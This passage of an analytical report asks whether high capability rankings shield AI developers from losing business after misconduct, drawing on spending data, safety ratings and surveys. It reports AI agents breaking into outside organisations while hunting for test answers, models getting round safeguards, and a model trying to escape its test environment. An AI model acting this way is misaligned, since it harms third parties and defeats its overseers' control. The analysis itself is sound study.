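Suppose the top-ranked model has a 6% chance of failing badly and the alternative has a 4% chance, but the employee who chooses between them would receive 20 units of blame if the top-ranked model failed and 50 if the alternative did. The expected blame is 1.2 units for the top-ranked model and 2.0 for the alternative, so an employee trying to minimize blame chooses the top-ranked model even though it fails more often. These numbers are invented, and the explanation rests on reasoning about incentives, not on an experiment.

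An employee who reasons this way need not trust the developer. The high rank would still keep customers from leaving, so a shield effect would appear in sales figures. The effect should be stronger in large organisations than among people spending their own money. It should also weaken once an incident becomes famous, because the employee may then have to explain why they ignored it. Even then, the choice remains defensible as long as most other companies stay with the developer.

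### Why capability is easier to look up than conduct

These mechanisms would be weaker if buyers could look up a developer's conduct as easily as its rank. Stanford HAI compared the results developers published for seven leading models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5. Almost all the developers reported scores on the standard capability tests, but most scores were missing for nine tests of safety and responsible behaviour, which covered subjects such as bias, misuse and manipulation. Only Claude Opus 4.5 had results on more than two of these nine tests.

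According to Stanford HAI, developers test their models for safety internally but rarely publish the results in a form that outsiders can compare. Public capability rankings also cover little about safety, partly because a measure of fairness that suits a hiring tool may make no sense in a hospital.

Even when safety scores can be compared across models, they may not help a buyer choose. Most models released in 2024 and 2025 scored between 0.90 and 0.98 out of 1 on HELM Safety, a set of tests covering social bias, self-harm and other risks. Scores that close may not show which of the leading models is safer.

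Incident records have a different weakness, which is that their totals depend on how incidents are collected. The AI Incident Database, whose editors review reports of AI systems that caused or nearly caused harm, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up 55% from 233 in 2024. A monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, searches the news automatically and counted 435 in January 2026 alone. Despite their different methods, both show a sharp rise.

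Neither count can serve as a ranking of developers. Many incidents are crimes committed by people using AI, such as a scam that used deepfake videos to impersonate the Chinese actor Jin Dong. The totals also aren't adjusted for how much people use each system, so a popular developer would appear more often than an obscure one with the same standards. Stanford HAI says the AI Incident Database leans towards English-language media and highly visible cases.

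### The conduct ratings that exist

The *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the most comprehensive rating of developers. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published it in July. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms, governance and plans for controlling very advanced AI. The indicators range from benchmark results to protection for whistleblowers, and two new ones cover how companies respond to serious incidents and handle military use. Anthropic came first with a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

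The index mostly assesses company practice, and much of its evidence comes from what companies choose to disclose. The five companies that answered the institute's survey took the top five places. Openness may reflect care about safety, but answering the survey is also one of the indicators. Another indicator is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence. A buyer who disagrees with the institute about policy might reasonably give some indicators less weight.

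AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, tests how models respond to prompts involving 12 kinds of hazard, including violent crime and child exploitation, and grades them from "Poor" to "Excellent". One part tests ordinary use, and another tests deliberate attempts to get round a model's safeguards. Stanford HAI reports that nearly every system scored lower under attack. However, the results from the trial version of the attack test identified models only by number, so a buyer could not use them to choose a supplier.

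A company can do well on one of these ratings and badly on the other. Mistral Large, tested with its safety filters, earned "very good" from AILuminate for ordinary use in 2025, while Mistral finished last in the 2026 safety index. The ratings are from different years, but they also measure different things. A model can refuse dangerous requests even if its developer has published no plan for managing serious risks. Similarly, a version of Grok had the lowest rate of made-up answers among 26 models in an Artificial Analysis test, at 22%, although its developer, xAI, failed the safety index.

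Newer ratings cover security and the behaviour of agents. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, found that the misuse safeguards of models from Anthropic and OpenAI held under testing, while those of models from Google and xAI did not. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports large differences in how leading models behave as agents, with open-weight models doing worst. Tests of agents are closer to the July intrusions than tests of chatbot answers are.

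There is little sign that these ratings affect purchases. eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) told business readers that the grades raised questions about how AI suppliers govern themselves, but warned that the scores do not certify how safely a model performs in production. Coverage like this can bring the grades to buyers' attention, but it doesn't show that anyone changed supplier because of them. Buyers may be receptive to better information, since 59% of organisations in a survey reported by Stanford HAI said gaps in knowledge were an obstacle to using AI responsibly.

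### Could a high rank be good evidence of care?

Buyers may have good reason to trust a high-ranked developer. Building safety filters, monitoring agents and finding a model's weaknesses all take skilled engineers and money, which the leading developers have. If capable developers also tend to be careful, a buyer with no better information should treat a high rank as evidence of care as well as capability.

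The rankings and safety grades give this argument some support. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each held or shared first place on the Artificial Analysis index between August and November 2026, and had the three best safety grades in July. There are 84 ways to choose three companies from nine, so if capability rankings and safety grades were unrelated, the same three would lead both lists about 1.2% of the time.

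A separate measure, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, scores developers out of 100 on how much they disclose about building, testing and releasing their models. Stanford HAI gives the 2025 scores, which point the same way for the companies in the safety index:

| Company | Safety grade and score, July 2026 | Transparency score, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | 46 |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | 35 |
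| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | 41 |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | 31 |
| Z.ai | D− (0.88) | not scored |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− (0.87) | 26 |
| xAI | F (0.65) | 14 |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | 32 |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | 18 |

Among companies competing to build the most capable models, a higher rank seems to go with more disclosure. The pattern is weaker among a wider group of companies. IBM scored 95 for transparency and the business software company Writer scored 72, far above all three capability leaders, though neither is in the safety index. A buyer willing to use a less capable model can find developers that disclose much more.

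A halo effect may also have influenced the safety grades, because the reviewers knew which companies they were grading and presumably knew which had the best models. Their detailed evidence should limit the effect, but Nisbett and Wilson's students could see and hear the instructor they were rating and still showed a halo effect. Grading anonymous descriptions of each company's practices would show how large the effect is, although experts would probably recognise some of the companies.

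Tests of individual models show a looser connection between capability and safety. Stanford HAI described a 2024 comparison of 11 models in which GPT-4 led on accuracy and robustness, but the much smaller Llama 2 7B was best at avoiding toxic output. FAR.AI's result for Google is a more recent exception, since Google is near the top of the capability rankings but its safeguards failed.

Rank is least useful for choosing among the leaders, the choice many buyers face. The July intrusions came from OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies with the highest safety grades, less than two months after the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June. A buyer could not have predicted the intrusions from the companies' ranks or grades. The disclosures may partly reflect openness, because a less open company might have kept a similar incident quiet. But the leaders' models can also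 do more damage when controls fail. According to the institute's report, Anthropic's Mythos found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities.

A high rank is reasonable evidence that a developer has the money and skill to run a serious safety programme, but much weaker evidence that it will put safety first when doing so is expensive. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, the four companies with the best grades, had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous limits.

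## What do companies weigh when they choose an AI supplier?

A company typically chooses an AI supplier in two stages. It first screens out suppliers that fail its basic requirements, then compares the rest on performance, price and fit with its systems. A developer can lose sales at either stage because of misconduct, but a high capability ranking helps it mainly at the second.

### The screen and the comparison

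In *Which Models Work Best for Your Enterprise AI Use Case*, Shattuck (2025) advises customers of Credo AI, which sells AI governance software, to first rule out any model that fails their essential requirements for security, compliance and infrastructure, however capable it is. They then weigh the remaining models on capability, safety, affordability and speed. *Toward Sustainable AI Deployment* (2026) proposes a similar method for firms that manage supply chains, with data governance, vendor risk and a minimum quality among the criteria for deciding which models are admissible. Both works recommend a method, but neither shows how many companies follow it.

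An incident could matter at several points:

| Stage | What the buyer checks | How an incident could matter |
|---|---|---|
| Screen | security certification | someone breaks into the supplier's systems |
| Screen | data handling | the supplier keeps or exposes customers' data |
| Screen | legal terms | a government order makes it risky to deal with the supplier |
| Screen | indemnity (a promise to cover the buyer if others sue) | the supplier stops covering a type of harm |
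| Screen | availability through an approved cloud | the cloud company withdraws the model |
| Comparison | performance | the model misbehaves on the buyer's own tasks |
| Comparison | price | the supplier offers discounts to worried customers |
| Comparison | fit | the buyer has to add controls before it can use the model |

Most of these checks concern risks to the buyer. In October 2026, AI agents run by the security startup Cathedral got into Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours, according to *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026). Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but not their conversations. A buyer's security team would have an obvious reason to ask about that breach. The July intrusions into other organisations' systems fit less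 easily into a review of whether a supplier can protect its customers' data.

Public rankings probably influence which models a company tests more than which one it buys. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends that banks and similar firms use benchmark results as a first filter, so that they can run their own tests on fewer models. It ranks models separately for different areas of a financial business and finds that the order varies substantially between areas. Open-weight models were competitive or ahead in several. A bank following this advice might closely test the regulatory knowledge of a model that scored well on IT management but badly on compliance.

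*Getting In Contract with Large Language Models* (2025) describes what buyers can learn about a model before they commit. They can check benchmark scores, read model cards (the documents in which developers describe their models), or attack a model themselves to see whether it misbehaves. Some benchmarks cover honesty and harmlessness, which gives buyers some evidence of how the model will behave.

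### When a safeguard fails the screen

The clearest recent case of a top model running into trouble during supplier screening began with a safety measure. From 9 June 2026, Anthropic kept all prompts and answers involving its most capable models for 30 days so that it could look for misuse. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* explains that the change affected organisations with "zero data retention" terms, under which Anthropic had agreed not to store what they sent. Nothing changed for consumers, because Anthropic already kept their data.

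TechRadar's *Microsoft limits employee use of Claude Fable 5 over data retention concerns* reported that Microsoft had restricted its employees' use of Claude Fable 5, one of the models affected, while its legal and compliance teams reviewed the rule. Microsoft was worried that staff would share confidential information with the model. Meanwhile, it was offering Fable 5 to its cloud customers, who could make their own decisions about the risk. Microsoft restricted its employees' use even though Fable 5 had just come first on the Artificial Analysis index.

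Microsoft objected to prompt storage, not to misconduct. Storing prompts helps a developer catch people who use its models for fraud or cyberattacks, which protects outsiders, but it also creates a second copy of a customer's confidential information. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Restricts Claude Fable 5 Access Amid AI Safety Review* observed that such safeguards can raise the compliance problems that zero-retention policies were meant to avoid. A developer can therefore lose sales by protecting third parties if the safeguards burden its customers.

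Anthropic changed its terms within three months. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026), published on 1 September, announced a system that stores the data in cloud infrastructure the customer controls. The company had worked on it with more than 100 customers in industries such as finance, healthcare and law. Eligible customers would get zero data retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 until the system was ready. *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported on 23 November that enterprise customers could now keep prompts and answers on their own servers.

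High capability may have helped Anthropic indirectly here. Customers who badly want a model have a reason to help its developer meet their requirements, whereas they might drop a weaker one. TechRepublic notes that Microsoft bars its employees from using DeepSeek, citing concerns about data security and Chinese propaganda. The two cases differ in too many ways to show that capability explains the different outcomes, since DeepSeek's critics object to its links with China as well as to its terms.

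The retention rule may also have cost Anthropic revenue. Its quarterly revenue grew by about 47% in the third quarter of 2026, down from about 144% in the second. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, lists the rule among the likely reasons for the slowdown, along with the unpopularity of several Claude models and the strength of OpenAI's Astra. Nobody has separated the effects of these causes, and a company growing that fast would probably have slowed down anyway.

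### When a dispute becomes a legal risk

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon shows how a developer's decision can affect private buyers who have no part in it. After Anthropic refused to lift its limits on military use, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that no company doing business with the US military could conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Casts Cloud of Doubt Over Anthropic’s AI Business*. This gave a bank or software firm with even one military contract a reason to consult its lawyers about using Claude.

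The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* summarises Anthropic's March court filings on the effects of the blacklisting. One customer paused a $15 million contract. A financial technology company cut its contract from $10 million to $5 million, saying the "situation" with the Pentagon made it unwilling to commit more. Anthropic said the blacklisting had disrupted talks with financial institutions over deals worth about $180 million, and that more than 100 business customers had contacted it with concerns. A partner also replaced Claude with a rival model in a project for the Food and Drug Administration. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Sees Clients Step Back Following Government Ban*, a lawyer for Anthropic told the court that a pharmaceutical company wanted to shorten its contract by ten months.

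Anthropic was asking the court to block the government's action, so it had an incentive to stress its losses. But it gave specific sums, which are better evidence than the general warnings in its prospectus. The paused contract and the reduced one totaled $20 million, a small amount for a company with $4.7 billion in revenue that quarter. Anthropic's finance chief said the company could lose "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026, depending partly on how broadly customers interpreted the order.

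Most of these customers seem to have been reacting to the government rather than to the refusal. A company that disapproved of the refusal could have left as soon as the dispute became public, with or without an order, but the filings don't show that any did. The filings also don't show that Anthropic's high rank protected it. Some customers paused or cut contracts despite that rank, and nobody knows what a lower-ranked developer would have lost.

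### What the surveys show

Menlo Ventures' *2026: The State of Enterprise AI*, published in November 2026, concludes that "money follows capability". It estimates that the companies that build the leading models received 69% of what businesses spent on deploying AI, up from 50% a year earlier. Menlo also estimates that Anthropic's share of API spending, the money businesses pay to connect models to their own software, rose from 40% to 55%, while OpenAI's rose from 27% to 31% and Google's fell from 21% to 9%.

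For the 2025 edition of *State of Generative AI in the Enterprise*, Menlo Ventures surveyed about 500 American decision-makers and combined their answers with its own model of the market. Outsiders cannot easily check the assumptions behind estimates of this kind. Menlo also gains if people think Anthropic is winning, because it has invested in the company. The website that carries the report also has Menlo's congratulations to Anthropic on its stock market listing.

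Ramp's payment records partly support Menlo's conclusion. Kharazian found that the most capable models from Anthropic and OpenAI accounted for 69.5% of spending on models in October, up from 67.7% in September. But capability alone doesn't easily explain Google's falling share, because its models also ranked near the top. Buyers must also have cared about something else, such as how well a model works as a coding agent or fits with the tools they already use.

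Menlo's figures for open-source models have a similar problem. These models account for 19% of usage and only 4% of spending. If both percentages cover the same market, customers pay about 5.6 times as much per unit of usage for closed models:

(96 / 81) ÷ (4 / 19) ≈ 5.6

Some of that premium surely pays for better performance. But open models are also cheap because many companies can host the same model and compete on price, and some buyers rule out certain developers before comparing models, as Microsoft does with DeepSeek. Low spending on open models is therefore weaker evidence of what buyers value than it first appears.

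Another investor's survey put OpenAI first. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, reports that OpenAI received about 56% of large companies' spending on models and that 44% of those companies used Anthropic in production. *Andreessen Horowitz Survey on Enterprise AI* says the sample was 100 technology leaders at Global 2000 companies. The survey is older than Menlo's and measures spending differently, which may explain why the results differ. It also found that the leading supplier depended on the task, so the "most capable model" can vary from buyer to buyer.

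Companies also weigh price, which mattered more in 2026 as their AI bills grew. *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (Axios, 2026) cites a survey by the consultancy Bain of nearly 1,000 companies, 40% of which reported that AI had cut their costs by less than 10%. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called concern about cost "the most fair criticism of AI so far".

In its August survey, VentureBeat asked a narrower question, about letting a model provider control how a company's agents work together. Marshall reports that 48 of the 169 respondents (28%) named inflexibility across models and tools as their main concern, and 27 (16%) named vendor lock-in. The respondents were self-selected, and even a random sample of that size would give the first figure a margin of error of about seven points. About half of the respondents (83) make the final decision on AI purchases. The answers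 suggest that many buyers want to be able to switch suppliers. That would also let them leave over an incident, but the survey doesn't show how many would.

Surveys about AI incidents are more relevant to this question. *AI incidents reach senior leaders while governance changes lag, IBM survey finds* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes one that IBM commissioned in September 2026. The polling firm Censuswide questioned 3,221 executives at organisations with at least 1,000 employees in six European countries, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Four in five said an AI-related incident had reached their board or senior leaders in the past year. Of those, 40% said their organisation had changed its AI governance policy or framework in response, or about a third of the whole sample.

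These incidents concerned the executives' own organisations, and a company can change its policy without changing its supplier. IBM also sells AI governance products, so it benefits when companies worry about governance. To measure how much buyers care about a supplier's treatment of outsiders, researchers would have to ask them whether they had rejected or dropped a supplier for that reason, and how much money they had moved.

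### Whose judgement counts

A small number of companies have far more influence on a developer's revenue than all its other customers. Kharazian's finding that 1% of businesses provide 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue is based on Ramp's customers, but Anthropic's own accounts show a similar concentration. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by a firm that researches private companies, reports that about 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026. Together they provided $26.1 billion, or 74% of revenue, and about 40 million smaller customers provided the rest.

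Anthropic's average large customer brought in about $2.2 million and its average small one about $230, so one large customer brought in as much as more than 9,000 small ones. If a million average small customers had quit in protest, Anthropic would have lost about 0.65% of its revenue. Its five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

The large customers in Ramp's data are mostly technology, finance and technical-services companies backed by venture capital. Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the spending that Kharazian could assign to a department in October. Much of this money therefore pays for code. Engineers can test code themselves, so they are likely to notice quickly when a rival's model does better. Kharazian calls these firms "highly correlated", so they might all cut back at once, for example if venture funding became scarce.

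Some large customers sell AI tools to other people and let those users make part of the choice of supplier. *Anthropic招股书，全招了* (程, 2026), a Chinese article that cites Reuters, reports that two unnamed customers each provided 12% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025. Some investors have guessed that they were the coding tools Cursor and GitHub Copilot, though nobody has confirmed this. Both tools let users choose among models from several developers, so a programmer who dislikes one developer can pick another's model without asking anyone in procurement.

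### Moving work without leaving

A company that changes suppliers has to rewrite and retest its software, train its staff and screen the new supplier. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) argues that the real protection for Anthropic's business is how deeply customers have built its coding agent, Claude Code, into the systems that test and release their software. It argues that benchmark leads fade within six to 12 months, while the cost of switching lasts. If that's right, a developer could keep its customers after an incident even if its rank had already slipped.

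A company can review its AI suppliers often and still decide each time that switching is too much trouble. *Harnessing Enterprise Value*, from the venture capital firm Madrona, found that 77% of companies reassess their AI vendors at least every six months and that 29% do so continuously. But クラウド Watch's *経営層の約7割が「主要なAIベンダーやAIモデルを切り替えることは難しい」と回答、IBM調査* (2026) reports an IBM survey in which about 70% of executives said it would be hard to switch their main AI vendor or model.

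Contracts probably do less than technology to keep customers with a supplier. In a survey for Battery Ventures' *State of Enterprise Tech Spending* (2026), technology executives said 55% of their contracts had historically lasted 25 to 36 months. In the same survey, 25% of respondents reported that their contracts now last that long, and 48% reported 13 to 24 months. These figures cover all kinds of technology.

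Contracts for AI models are often even easier to cancel. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage. Many of its contracts let customers cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. According to Sacra, customers had committed to $13.8 billion of future purchases at the end of September. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was almost $17 billion, so those commitments would cover less than 11 weeks of revenue at that rate.

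A company that already uses two suppliers can respond to an incident by shifting its spending between them, without cancelling either contract. Suppose it spends $1 million a month on models, 80% with supplier A and 20% with supplier B. After an incident at A, it moves to an even split. A's monthly revenue from this customer falls from $800,000 to $500,000, a drop of 37.5%, but the customer still counts towards A's business adoption rate. Likewise, a count of customers would not have changed when the financial technology company halved its Claude contract. Because B has already passed the company's screen, most of the work of switching is already done.

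Companies move work between AI suppliers, though the documented reasons are mostly selfish. Sacra reports that firms shift tasks between OpenAI and Anthropic as new releases change which model does a task best. Spellbook, which makes software for reviewing contracts, moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product. Spellbook was responding to a supplier's behaviour, but that behaviour threatened its own business.

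Anthropic is trying to make it harder for business customers to switch suppliers. Kahn reports that it offers them discounts if they sign multi-year deals with a minimum spend they cannot cancel. If many accept, the effect of a future incident may not show up in sales until those contracts expire.

### What an incident has to outweigh

An invented purchase shows how a buyer might weigh an incident in the comparison stage. A company has 10,000 tasks a month for an AI agent. Supplier A's model completes 85% of them and supplier B's completes 65%, at the same price. Each success is worth $20. A's advantage over a year is

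(0.85 − 0.65) × 10,000 × $20 × 12 = $480,000

The company then learns of an incident at A and fears that A's agent could cause it a $1 million loss, for example by deleting important records. On average, it does better by leaving A only if

increase in the yearly chance of the loss × $1,000,000 > $480,000

A buyer who cares only about its own profit would leave A only if the incident raised the chance of the loss by more than 48 percentage points, say from 2% to over 50%. Few incidents would justify so large a change, so the buyer stays with A.

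The answer depends heavily on how far apart the two models are and how much the buyer could lose:

| Gap in tasks completed | A's yearly advantage | Rise in risk that outweighs it, $1 million loss | Rise in risk that outweighs it, $10 million loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | $480,000 | 48 points | 4.8 points |
| 5 points | $120,000 | 12 points | 1.2 points |
| 2 points | $48,000 | 4.8 points | 0.48 points |

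In this example, A's lead on the buyer's own tasks protects it. First place on a public ranking gives little protection if the second-placed model does the work almost as well, and the gaps between top models have been shrinking. A hospital or bank, which could lose far more than $1 million, should react to smaller increases in risk than a firm that uses AI to draft advertisements would.

If moving to B would cost $100,000, the risk from A must rise by 58 percentage points, rather than 48, to justify leaving in the first year. If instead A charges $200,000 a year more than B, a rise of 28 points is enough. A small company that a $1 million loss would bankrupt should leave after a smaller rise in risk than these averages imply. Buyers also have to guess the change in risk, and they may learn little from an incident elsewhere about how an agent will behave in their own systems.

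The company's calculation leaves out harm to outsiders. Suppose the incident showed that A's agents would probably do $5 million of damage a year to strangers. Society would be far better off if the company chose B, but the company itself would still be $480,000 better off with A. The result changes if a court makes the buyer pay, if its customers object, or if its managers will give up profit to avoid the harm. A government can also change it, as Hegseth did when he gave military contractors their own reason to avoid Anthropic.

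## Did businesses leave after OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents broke into other organisations?

Ramp's payment data show that OpenAI and Anthropic each had a larger share of American businesses as customers in October 2026 than in June, before the July intrusions. This fits what we would expect if customers considered only their own profit, because the intrusions harmed organisations that had no say in whose models other firms bought. Some customers may still have left unnoticed, and the incidents hurt both companies in ways that sales figures don't measure.

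### What the companies disclosed

*Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) dates the attack on Hugging Face to 9–13 July. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an AI agent had broken in, but it did not know whose agent it was. Five days later, OpenAI admitted that models it was testing were responsible. The models had been looking for the answers to a test of hacking skill. OpenAI later found that they had also broken into four accounts on four other services. Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) reports that a customer of the technology company Modal Labs was among the victims.

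Anthropic then searched its own records and announced on 30 July that Claude models had broken into three organisations during security tests. *OpenAI, Anthropic Reveal Their Models Breached Organizations* (Mousicos, 2026) describes two differences that Anthropic pointed out. Its models had reached the internet through a connection left open by mistake, while OpenAI's had exploited a previously unknown software flaw. Anthropic had also found its incidents itself, while OpenAI came forward only after Hugging Face had gone public. Customers who cared about conduct therefore had some reason to prefer Anthropic.

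Many more episodes came to light in September. According to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which models had done something an outside evaluator would consider problematic, such as getting round a safeguard. Most had caused no known real-world harm, and some came from tests designed to provoke bad behaviour. In more serious cases, OpenAI's agents had put 53 images from ChatGPT users online and broken into an Australian government website.

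The total depends partly on how much testing the companies do. In an experiment where Claude Opus 5.5 could finish its task only by escaping its test environment, it tried to escape in 1.5% of runs. At that rate, 100,000 runs would produce 1,500 attempts.

### Adoption before and after

Ramp's monthly adoption rates cover the period from the last month before the intrusions to the third full month after the disclosures:

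| Month, 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | 42.4% | 39.5% | last month before the intrusions |
| July | 43.5% | 39.7% | disclosures on 21 and 30 July; GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 launched |
| August | 43.8%, later revised to 43.5% | 39.8%, later revised to 39.5% | price cuts at both companies |
| September | 43.8% | 40.6% | reports of many more episodes |
| October | 44.8% | 40.6% | further fall in prices |

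Ramp published the June figures in *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026), the July figures in *Cracks in the AI Thesis*, and the initial August figures in *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026). The September rates and the revisions come from Ramp's data page, and the October rates come from Kharazian.

Most firms that left OpenAI on 22 July would already have paid it that month and would still appear in the July figure, so August is the first month in which departures could show clearly. Ramp first reported that OpenAI's rate rose by 0.09 percentage points in August, or about 77 firms in a sample of 85,000. The later revision removed 0.3 points, or about 255 firms. Because the revision was larger than the reported rise, the August figure is not evidence of a gain or a loss.

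OpenAI's rate had slipped by about 0.1 points in both May and June, so the company would probably have grown little without the incident. At that pace, its rate would have been about 39.1% in October, but it reached 40.6%.

The size of Anthropic's shortfall depends on the forecast. Its rate rose by 1.4 points in June. If it had risen that much in each of the next four months, it would have reached 48% in October, 3.2 points above the actual figure. But growth was slowing before Anthropic disclosed anything, from 2.5 points in May to 1.4 in June and 1.1 in July. If each monthly gain had kept shrinking by about a fifth, as it did between June and July, the rate would have reached 45.6%, only 0.8 points, or roughly 660 firms, above the actual figure. The incident is one of several possible reasons for that gap.

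OpenAI beat its earlier trend, while Anthropic fell short of its own. If customers had been punishing misconduct, OpenAI should have done worse than Anthropic, because its incident was more serious and it did not discover the intrusion first. Kharazian, Ramp's economist, gave commercial reasons in August, saying that OpenAI's newest products appealed to developers and that Anthropic's Fable suffered from its cost and its rules on storing data (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market*).

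### What happened to spending

Spending changed more than customer numbers did. OpenRouter is the market where customers who wanted to punish OpenAI could have left most easily, yet OpenAI overtook Anthropic there in the week of 7 September, less than seven weeks after admitting to the Hugging Face intrusion.

*Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users* (2026) reports that OpenAI's total annualised revenue had also risen 35% since the start of the quarter, to more than $40 billion, and attributes the growth to the launch of GPT-5.6 in July. Some of that growth probably came before OpenAI's disclosure, which was three weeks into the quarter.

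OpenAI had named GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version of GPT-5.6 on sale, as one of the models behind the intrusion. Axios reports that OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test, so customers were not buying quite the same system. Businesses still used Sol despite its public link to the break-in. According to Ramp, it made up 25% of the tokens they bought from OpenAI in July.

Claude Fable 5, which had topped the Artificial Analysis index in June, sold less well. It made up only 6% of the tokens businesses bought from Anthropic and cost about twice as much as Sol. Ramp concluded that its extra performance was not worth the price to most businesses. Ranking first can't do much to keep customers who won't pay for the top model, although it may draw attention to the developer's cheaper models.

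Fortune (2026) reported on 9 September that the top 1% of spenders had cut their spending per employee by nearly 10% in August. This early figure looked like a penalty, but Ramp suggested summer holidays and lower prices as causes in its letter, and warned that late transactions could change the number.

Ramp first put the August median for this group at $7,205 per employee, down 9.7% from $7,976 in July. Its data page now gives $8,568 for August, which is a 7.4% rise unless Ramp has also raised the July figure again. Anyone who tested for a scandal effect in early September would have found an apparent one, caused mostly or entirely by late records.

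Businesses also moved towards weaker models. The most capable models' share of tokens fell from a peak of 53% in August to 45% in early September. Some firms may have become wary of models that could break into other people's systems, but the businesses that spoke to Ramp said they had made cheaper models the default for their staff to save money, since those models worked well enough.

Falling prices make spending a poor guide to whether customers are leaving. OpenAI's share of token spending among firms that use Ramp's tracking product fell by nine points between late September and late October, just after the reports about leaked images and government websites. Ramp also gives token volumes. Total volume rose 37.1%, while OpenAI's share of it slipped from 40.2% to 37.2%:

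change in OpenAI's volume = 1.371 × (37.2 ÷ 40.2) ≈ 1.27

These firms therefore used about 27% more OpenAI tokens than four weeks earlier, while spending about 14% less on them. Customers who are leaving don't usually increase their use by a quarter. Anthropic's volume grew faster, by about 46%, but it had released Claude Opus 5.5 in late September, which could explain the difference even if no customers reacted to OpenAI's conduct. But in Kharazian's monthly totals, spending on OpenAI grew faster in October than spending on Anthropic, which rose only 0.5%.

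Businesses also gave AI more contact with their customers. Customer service and support teams' share of the AI spending that Kharazian could assign to a department rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October. He thinks they may be using it for chatbots. The figures cover all AI suppliers, and a chatbot usually has less freedom than a coding agent. Still, this use grew quickly, when a general loss of trust in how models behave should have slowed it.

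### Where could unhappy customers have gone?

Between 21 and 30 July, OpenAI had admitted an intrusion but Anthropic had not. OpenAI customers who objected could have moved work to a close rival with no known similar incident, and about half the businesses that used either company already paid both. If many customers moved work, Anthropic's usage should have jumped during those nine days.

Monthly figures are too coarse to show such a jump. Anthropic gained 1.1 points in July, less than in May or June, so a large inflow of new customers is unlikely. But firms that already paid both companies could have shifted work from one to the other without the figures showing it. Ramp can track daily token use among firms that use its tracking product. Comparing those nine days with the weeks before them would be one of the best tests available, particularly if it included only firms that already had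 accounts with both companies. The launch of Claude Opus 5 in late July would make the last few days harder to interpret.

After 30 July, Google was the obvious choice for customers who wanted to avoid both OpenAI and Anthropic, since the July disclosures did not involve its models. Its share of token spending in Ramp's tracking data was only 1.6% in late September and 1.9% in late October. Those figures may understate Google's business, because many companies buy its models through its cloud service, but they show no sign of a large move to Google.

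Google did gain on OpenRouter at the end of November, but after launching a new model. EconoTimes' *Google Models Take First 2026 Spending Lead Over Anthropic on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that users spent more on Google's models than on Anthropic's for the first time that year. According to Radar Digital's *Google surpasses Anthropic on OpenRouter for the first time in 2026* (2026), Google's share of the two companies' combined spending rose by more than ten points in a week, to 51.5%, after it launched Gemini 4 Neon.

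That shift makes it hard to argue that developers stayed with OpenAI and Anthropic in August only because they could not move. When a new model came out four months after the intrusions, a lot of money moved within days. Switching costs may still have kept many large companies from switching.

Open-weight models also gained little. Ramp roughly measures their adoption by tracking payments to platforms that host many different models. The share of AI-buying businesses that used such platforms rose from 4.5% in January to 5.8% in June and 6.4% in August, or about 0.26 points a month up to June and 0.3 points a month after that. If many businesses had left the two leading companies, the rise should have been sharper. In June, 96.4% of the businesses on these platforms also paid OpenAI or Anthropic, so most were adding a supplier rather than replacing one.

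SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, gained the most in October, when its adoption rate rose 2.2 percentage points to 6.3%, according to Kharazian. SpaceXAI had failed the Future of Life Institute's safety index in July, so buyers looking for a better-behaved supplier were unlikely to choose it.

Customers had other suppliers and moved to them when price or performance gave them a reason, so the lack of a clean alternative does little on its own to explain why customers stayed. Perhaps no other supplier was good enough until Google released Gemini 4, but in that case capability was keeping customers with OpenAI and Anthropic, as the shield effect predicts.

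### Could customers have left without anyone noticing?

New customers could have hidden some departures. From August to October, OpenAI's rate rose 1.1 percentage points on revised figures, or about 935 firms in a sample of 85,000. If OpenAI had lost one customer in 20 over that period, or about 1,700 firms, it would have needed about 2,600 new customers to show the same gain.

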